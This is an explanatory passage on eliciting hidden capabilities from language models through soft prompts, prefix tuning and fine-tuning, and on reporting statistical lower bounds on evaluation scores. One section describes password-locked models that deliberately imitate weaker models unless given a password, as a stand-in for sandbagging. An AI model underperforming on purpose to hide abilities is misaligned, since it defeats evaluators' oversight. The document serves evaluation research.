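Let a₁ and a₂ be the attention outputs at the shared token without a prompt, and b₁ and b₂ the outputs that would lead to the correct answers. The prompt contributes the same vector p in both examples, because p depends only on the prompt and the shared token. The prompt therefore has to satisfy

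αp + (1 − α)a₁ = b₁

βp + (1 − β)a₂ = b₂

where α and β are its shares of the attention in the two examples, both strictly between 0 and 1. Now choose the examples so that a₁ is at right angles to a₂, b₁ and b₂. By the first equation, p must point partly away from a₁, to cancel what a₁ contributes. By the second, p must be at right angles to a₁. No vector can do both. Adding more vectors to the prompt doesn't help, because together they still contribute a single p.

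In experiments on three such datasets, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point stopped reducing the error. Training the part of the layer that processes each position separately brought the error almost to zero. So did a small LoRA update to the same part.

The proof requires the model to produce exact output vectors, whereas a benchmark usually requires only that the right token gets the highest probability. A prompt could miss both target vectors slightly and still score 100%. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also left open whether the construction extends to several layers. For deeper models, they proved a weaker limit that applies only if a change in any layer's input produces a smaller change in its output. Under that condition, two different inputs can't lead to the same output, so a prompt can't fit a dataset that requires them to. The condition is harder to meet when the prompt's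 vectors are large, and the vectors of a soft prompt they trained for LLaMA 7B kept growing until the loss levelled off.

These results are compatible with proofs that soft prompts can do almost anything, because those proofs choose the model's weights so that it can read instructions from the prompt. An evaluator has to work with whatever weights pre-training produced. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues themselves proved that a suitable transformer exists for which prompts can approximate any function in a very broad class. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a single vector can specify the answer to every possible one-token question, but the prompt is a lookup table and the model just retrieves the right entry.

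### Two coins

In Genewein and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, a soft prompt was enough to make a network predict a single coin of known bias, but not a mixture of two coins. In the mixture, each sequence came from a coin that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, chosen with equal probability. A good predictor should start by giving heads a 50% chance, then settle on 20% or 80% as it sees more flips.

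Suppose the first ten flips contain three heads. The odds are 256 to 1 in favour of the 20% coin, so the ideal prediction for the next flip is a 20.2% chance of heads. The pre-trained network had learned to treat every bias as equally likely, and under that assumption the ideal prediction is (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 33%.

A prompt made of flips can't fix this, because the network treats the flips as evidence about one coin. Suppose the prompt has 20 flips, 4 of them heads. If the next ten flips include three heads, the prompt improves the predicted chance of heads from 33% to 25%. But if the sequence comes from the other coin and includes seven heads, the prompt lowers the prediction from 67% to 37.5%, when it should be about 80%. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would make the network more confident that the coin is fair, which is wrong in both cases.

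Soft prompts improved the predictions but didn't reach the optimum, even when lengthened from 6 vectors to 25. Both full fine-tuning and LoRA on the transformer reached it. Genewein and colleagues note that their theory strictly covers only prompts made of real flips, so the soft prompts' shortfall is an experimental result that a better optimiser or a larger network might change.

In this case, fine-tuning probably taught the network something new. Its earlier training included coins with biases near 20% and 80%, but never a setting where only those two kinds of coin existed, and all the fine-tuning data came from that setting. A language model could have a similar problem if a task required it to consider two specific possibilities and rule out everything between them.

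### Training vectors at every layer

Prefix tuning is less restricted than a soft prompt because it sets vectors directly at every layer. A soft prompt sets vectors only at the input, so their contribution at layer 20 depends on how the first 19 frozen layers transform them. Prefix tuning can therefore match any soft prompt, and many prefixes have effects that no soft prompt can reproduce.

Li and Liang found that training vectors only at the input performed significantly worse than their full method, prefix tuning. They concluded that expressive power increases from text prompts to input vectors to prefix tuning. Placing the trained vectors between the input and the output, instead of in front of both, also worked less well than prefix tuning.

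In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) found a similar ranking of methods on harder tasks. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on worked reasoning and tested it on the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Soft prompts gave only modest gains, even though they tried lengths from 1 to 1,024 vectors. Prefix tuning reached 41.92%, ahead of both LoRA and full fine-tuning. No method helped on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The score stayed near the original 13% with prefix tuning and fell to about 10% when the weights were trained.

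Fine-tuning doesn't always find more than a soft prompt. Gupta and colleagues also prove that, within one attention layer, prefix tuning can do things that LoRA can't. LoRA changes how the layer transforms the input, so the input and the LoRA matrices both limit how many new directions it can add to the layer's output. If all the input vectors lie along one line, LoRA can add only one new direction, however large its matrices are, while a prefix of two vectors can add two. This is compatible with Petrov and colleagues' result, because adding a new direction to the output is different from changing the weights of the input words relative to each other.

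An evaluator who finds little ability with a soft prompt should therefore try prefix tuning before concluding that only changing the weights would help. But the model in this experiment learned from a large set of worked solutions, so its gain on GPQA-Diamond may come from new reasoning skills as well as ones it already had.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

To test elicitation methods, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the input contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Fine-tuning on one locked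 ability could also unlock others, even some with different passwords. When they had scores but no demonstrations, reinforcement learning still often worked, but less reliably.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared fine-tuning with text prompts and activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built a more resistant kind, trained to disrupt its own internal representations when the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, text prompts recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, while steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

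Neither comparison included soft prompts, so they don't show whether a soft prompt would do as well as fine-tuning or fail where text prompts failed. The limits on attention shouldn't prevent a soft prompt from unlocking the model, because the password is itself a text prompt. If the password has five tokens, a soft prompt of five vectors in the same position could reproduce it exactly. A soft prompt that works therefore exists, but gradient descent might not find it from an ordinary starting point.

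Nordby argues that a model built by gradient descent can't easily hide its workings from gradients, which implies that training a soft prompt should uncover hidden abilities. It helps that the evaluator supplies the correct answers for training, so it doesn't matter if the model would have written deliberately bad ones. Fine-tuning's success on password-locked models also suggests that gradients can often reach hidden abilities.

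Fine-tuning follows the gradient with respect to the weights, while soft prompt training follows the gradient with respect to the input, which can be tiny even when the weight gradient is not. In Petrov and colleagues' equation, a small change in v_s changes the layer's output at position i by αᵢ times as much, where αᵢ is the share of its attention that the position gives the trained vector. If that share is a millionth, almost no gradient reaches the vector through that position. Training may then never reach a very different vector that would get much more attention.

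A password check could have the same effect. If getting four of five tokens right changes nothing, gradient descent gets no signal that it is close. In principle, a developer could build in a cryptographic check that makes it impractical for anyone to find the password from the weights. Gradient descent seems unlikely to produce such a check by itself, so Nordby's argument is stronger for abilities hidden by ordinary training than for those a person has locked. Nordby doesn't treat the argument as a proof.

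A direct test would train soft prompts, initialized from ordinary words, on password-locked models and compare them with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. It would need a control model that never had the ability, to show how much the demonstrations teach. It should use more than one demonstration. A single long answer may be enough for fine-tuning, but Li and Liang's prefixes were unreliable even with 50 to 500 examples when initialized with random values.

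### Long agent tasks

Many safety evaluations now test whether a model can finish a long task by itself, such as fixing a bug in a large program. The model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times. Ordinary soft-prompt training doesn't suit such tasks because it works by raising the probability of a known correct answer. A program can be fixed in many ways, and what the model should do at step 50 depends on what happened in the first 49. Often the evaluator can only check whether the final program works.

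One option is to train the soft prompt on records of successful attempts. If the model sometimes succeeds, the records can come from its own attempts, and training on them can make it succeed more often. If it never succeeds, the records have to come from people or a stronger model, and the trained prompt may then give the model their methods.

The other option is reinforcement learning on the soft prompt. With *R* equal to 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, the gradient of the success rate is

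∇ₛ E[R] = E[R × ∇ₛ log p(actions | S)]

where p is the probability of the actions the model took, given the soft prompt *S* and what the model had seen at each step. An evaluator estimates this average from a batch of attempts, and failed attempts contribute nothing. If the model succeeds once in 20 attempts, a batch of 64 has a 96% chance of containing at least one success. If it succeeds once in 1,000, the chance is only 6%, and most batches give no direction at all. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning has the same problem, so it isn't a special weakness of soft prompts. Partial credit for intermediate steps helps both methods, if the evaluator can say which steps matter.

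Soft prompts also have difficulty with long inputs. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that a prefix loses influence as the text after it grows, because the two share a fixed amount of attention. If every token gets equal weight, ten trained vectors together receive about 1% of the attention when followed by 1,000 ordinary tokens, and 0.01% when followed by 100,000. To keep their 1% in the longer text, each vector would need about a hundred times the weight of an ordinary token. Training can produce such vectors, but a prompt that works on short attempts may lose its effect as an attempt gets longer. A change to the model's weights applies at every position and isn't diluted in this way.

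## In what sense is the score a lower bound?

A soft prompt's score on fresh questions is a lower bound on the best score that someone with the same access to the model could get. Another prompt might do much better, and the bound doesn't apply to people who can only type text. The bound also needs a margin of error, because a prompt can do well on one set of questions by luck.

### Capability as the best available score

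What a model can do depends on the help it gets, so a precise definition has to name the permitted help. Let A be a set of permitted interventions, such as all soft prompts of ten vectors or all text prompts of up to 2,000 tokens. For each intervention *s* in A, let V(s) be the model's expected score on a new question from the task. The model's capability relative to A is the best of these expected scores:

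C(A) = max { V(s) : s in A }

(If scores only approach a highest value without reaching it, C(A) is that value.) For every *s* in A, it follows that

V(s) ≤ C(A)

so any single prompt in the set gives a lower bound. If three prompts have expected scores of 20%, 45% and 62%, then C(A) is at least 20%, at least 45% and at least 62%. All three statements are true, but the last one implies the others, so the evaluator should report the largest valid bound. Bad prompts don't weaken it.

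*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes another definition, from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This is closer to how people ordinarily use the word, but it's hard to say whether a base model that answers a question and then repeats it was trying. Defining capability by interventions avoids that problem, but then a prompt that teaches the task counts like any other unless the evaluator excludes such prompts from the set.

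Some evaluators use "upper bound" for the best performance a model can reach. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), for example, describes finding the upper bound of what agents can achieve as a pressing objective. In the notation above, that upper bound is C(A), and the best score anyone has found so far is a lower bound on it.

### Why a failed search sets no upper limit

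Suppose an evaluator tries 200 prompts and the model gets none of 500 questions right with any of them. Each result puts an upper limit on that prompt's true success rate, since a rate above 0.6% would produce no successes less than 5% of the time. But C(A) is the maximum over the whole set, including the prompts the evaluator never tried. The 200 failures therefore establish only the trivial lower bound that C(A) is at least zero.

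Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about safety testing in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). A success shows that the model can do at least that much, and safeguards have to allow for an unknown amount beyond it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this a commonplace and adds that a claim that a model can't do something is only as good as the effort spent trying to get the model to do it.

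Upper bounds come from testing every prompt in the set or from a proof. In the coin-flip experiments, testing all 64 text prompts showed which was best. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes a limit that can be established without a search. A system that can't tell two inputs apart has to respond to both in the same way. Some versions of BERT convert all text to lower case, so "Polish" and "polish" become the same input. If two questions differ only in that capital letter and have different answers, no prompt can make the model answer both correctly.

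A failed search can still be evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has some ability, and that the search would find it 80% of the time if it were there. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

The 80% is hard to know. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do autonomously, suggests trying the evaluation procedure on a password-locked model. An evaluator who did this with many such models could estimate how often the search succeeds, though an ability locked on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one a model just doesn't show.

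### Whose capability the score bounds

Someone who holds a model's weights can train soft prompts, fine-tune the model or just type text. A user of a chat service can only type text. The second set of interventions is part of the first, so

C(text only) ≤ C(weights)

A text prompt's score is a lower bound on the best score possible with either text or soft prompts, whereas a soft prompt's score is a lower bound only on the best score possible with soft prompts. In the object-detection study, the soft prompts averaged 14.2 and the best text search 12.5. If we ignore sampling error, someone with the weights could get at least 14.2 and someone limited to text at least 12.5. The 1.7-point gap between these lower bounds doesn't show that text users are worse off by that amount, because a text prompt nobody has found might close it.

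Nordby supposes that there is often a text prompt that would bring out behaviour similar to a soft prompt's, but didn't test this. Where there is one, the soft prompt gives early warning of what users may eventually find, but an evaluator can't assume there is one in any particular case. Longer text prompts may also score higher than the soft prompt.

The relevant bound depends on the threat. METR lists cases in which people could modify the model: the developer releases the weights, someone steals them, or lab staff misuse their access. A soft-prompt score is directly relevant in these cases, though the same people could also fine-tune the model, which may give a higher bound. If the public can reach the model only through a chat window, the evaluator needs a score from text prompts. METR warns that even then it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools could achieve.

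The lower bound also assumes access to labelled examples. If a soft prompt is trained on 640 expert answers, its score is a lower bound on what someone with the model's weights and comparable answers could achieve. But once the prompt is trained, anyone who has the file and runs the same open model can use it without the answers.

### From a test score to a bound

V(s) is an expected score, and a test gives only an estimate of it. The estimate supports a valid bound under these conditions:

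1. The test questions played no part in training the prompt or in choosing its length, learning rate or stopping point.
2. The evaluator fixed one prompt before seeing any test scores.
3. The reported bound allows for sampling error.
4. If the claim is that the model already had the ability, there is evidence that the prompt didn't teach it, such as results from random controls.

Condition 4 isn't needed for a claim about what someone with the model's weights and the same examples could get it to do. Even if training taught the model the task, that person could run the same training, so the score is still a lower bound on the performance they could get.

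Suppose a soft prompt meets the first two conditions and the model gets 310 of 500 test questions right. The score is 62%, and its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) ≈ 0.0217

A one-sided 95% bound subtracts 1.645 standard errors:

0.62 − 1.645 × 0.0217 ≈ 0.584

So the evaluator can report that the expected score is at least 58.4%, with 95% confidence. If many evaluators calculated bounds this way on fresh sets of questions, about 5% of the bounds would be too high. With 2,500 questions and the same score, the bound would be 60.4%.

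The calculation treats the questions as independent. If the model makes five attempts at each of 500 questions, the evaluator should average the attempts for each question first, because 2,500 attempts at 500 questions carry less information than 2,500 different questions. NIST, the US standards institute, has tested, on 22 models and three benchmarks, a more efficient way to quantify this uncertainty. The method uses a statistical model that also estimates how hard each question is.

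The bound also applies only to questions like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It should do about as well on other questions from that set, but it could do better or worse on real attacks, which don't come from a standard set.

A very small test can show that a model is able to do a task, but it gives only a weak lower bound on how often the model succeeds. One success in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 5%, because a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding on its first try. Five successes in five attempts raise the bound to about 55%.

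### Picking the winner on the test questions

Soft-prompt training produces many candidates. For example, five random seeds, four learning rates and ten saved checkpoints give 200 prompts. If the evaluator scores them all on the test questions and reports the highest score, the bound no longer holds, because that score is partly due to luck.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 500 questions. Every candidate had the same true score, 59.6%, so any difference between their observed scores was luck. The table shows how far the best observed score was above the true score, on average.

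| Candidates | Excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points |

With 50 candidates, the typical winner therefore scored about 63.6%. The formula above then gives a "lower bound" of 60.1%, which is higher than every candidate's true score.

Unequal searching also distorts comparisons. When one of two equally good systems had 50 candidates and the other had three, the one with 50 scored higher 94% of the time. An evaluator who kept the best test score from 50 soft prompts and the best from three text prompts would probably conclude that soft prompts were better, even if they weren't.

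The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on the development set and test only that prompt. If the evaluator fixed 50 prompts in advance and has already tested them all on the test set, a wider margin also works. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error among the 50 prompts, so each gets 0.1%. That raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 3.09, and a winning score of 62% then gives a lower bound of 55.3%.

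Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure called SIREN, which uses one pool of questions both to choose among candidates and to score them:

1. Finish all training and searching on other data, and freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Split the evaluation questions at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half, and give higher weights to candidates with higher scores.
4. Score every candidate on the second half, and take the weighted average of these scores.
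5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times.

A candidate with score sₖ on the first half gets the weight

wₖ = exp(sₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour the leaders. Step 6 accounts for the fact that a question can influence the result in two ways, by changing the weights and by changing the scores they multiply. In the simulation, SIREN stayed within 0.3 points of the truth for every number of candidates.

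However, SIREN estimates the expected score of a candidate picked at random according to these weights, not the score of the best candidate. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. With two candidates at 40% and 62%, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.55, and SIREN's estimate would be about 52%. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so the estimate is still a valid lower bound on capability once the evaluator subtracts the sampling error, but it's a loose one. At a temperature of 0.1, the same candidates would give 59.8%.

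Always taking the top candidate would give an even tighter bound, but it makes the uncertainty estimate less reliable when candidates are close. In another simulation, 95% intervals contained the target as little as 89.8% of the time under that rule, compared with at least 93.7% for weights at a temperature of 0.1.

SIREN's advantage in the paper's main tables is also easy to overstate. The tables cover text prompts and prompting programs for 11 models, on mathematics and law questions. The winner's score appears 1 to 3 points too high on average, but it is compared with SIREN's own weighted average, which is naturally lower than the best candidate's score. When Zhang and colleagues used fresh data to check each method against the quantity it was meant to estimate, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's by 0.24.

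SIREN needs only a score for each candidate on each question, so it would work for soft prompts too. An evaluator who wants the tightest bound for one prompt should still use a separate development set if there are enough examples. SIREN is more useful for comparing whole methods of finding prompts, such as soft-prompt training and GEPA.

### How evaluators elicit capabilities now

METR's guidelines recommend basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, along with good scaffolding, software that lets the model run commands and manage a long task. Evaluators should improve this setup on development tasks and then run it on test tasks. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the evaluators may have tuned the setup too closely to the development tasks.

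METR allows evaluators to count some failed test runs as successes if a little more work would fix the failure, such as a refusal or a formatting error. The resulting score can be higher than anything the model achieved, so it isn't strictly a lower bound. It estimates what people could reach with moderate effort, which is useful for judging risk. METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team look for one. In 2024, METR described these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

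The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The institute also uses elicitation experiments to study what different kinds of malicious actors could do with their skills and computing power, which puts the idea of a permitted set into practice.

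The most recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends changing prompts by hand or with a language model, recording every setting tried, and reporting uncertainty. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. For the same score, fewer test questions give a lower bound. With 250 test questions instead of 500, a score of 62% gives a bound of only 57.0%, so an evaluator with few questions has to choose between using more of them to find a better prompt and using more to make the score precise.

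None of these three documents includes soft prompts in its elicitation advice. One likely reason is that outside evaluators often have only text access. The guidance is also still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft standard in early 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

Developers have other options because they control the training. In a 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model), Anthropic describes an evaluation of influence campaigns that included a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual refusals. A score from such a version is a lower bound on what someone who could remove the refusals might get, but a customer using the released model might get less.

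### What a report should state

A reader needs enough detail to know which set of interventions the bound refers to and how hard the evaluator searched. The table shows what a report on the example above might contain. All the figures are invented, and the bounds are one-sided at 95%.

| Item | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 10 vectors before the question, starting from common words | Defines the intervention |
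| Training data | 640 examples, plus 200 for development | Shows what the prompt could have learned and what others would need |
| Training | 80 steps of 8 examples, learning rate 0.001 | Lets others repeat it |
| Search | 5 seeds and 4 learning rates, with the winner chosen on the development set | Shows how many candidates competed |
| Soft-prompt score | 310 of 500, bound 58.4% | Bounds what someone with the weights can get |
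| Best text prompt | 265 of 500, bound 49.3% | Bounds what a text-only user can get |
| Random controls | 15 of 500 with random weights, 40 of 500 with shuffled answers | Help to show whether the prompt taught the task |
| Fine-tuning | 345 of 500, bound 65.6% | Gives a higher bound for someone with the weights |

In this example, a report on the risk from stolen weights should lead with 65.6%, and a report on a chat service should lead with 49.3%. The soft prompt's 58.4% is the best figure for what the model can do when only its input is changed.

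The soft prompt and the text prompt must come from searches with equal effort, or the comparison will mostly reflect how long each search ran. Both searches should have the same examples and about the same computing time. An AutoPrompt step takes far more computation than a soft-prompt step, so running the same number of steps would not make the effort equal. Effort also includes people's time, so it is unequal if someone spent a week adjusting learning rates and an afternoon on the text.

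Reporting the best development score after each hour of searching would help readers judge whether more searching might have raised it. A blog post from the AI Security Institute, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks. If the score is still rising when the search ends, that suggests the bound is loose, but a plateau is weaker evidence that the bound is tight, because the search may be stuck.

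The report should also give the score for every seed, including the failures. If four seeds reach about 60% on the development set and one stays at 5%, the ability is fairly easy to find with those settings. If only one seed in five reaches about 60%, an evaluator who had trained a single prompt would probably have missed the ability. The report should include soft prompts that never worked, too. They don't set an upper limit on what the model can do, but reporting them helps the next evaluator avoid repeating them, which is why the AI Security Institute has its own researchers report negative results.
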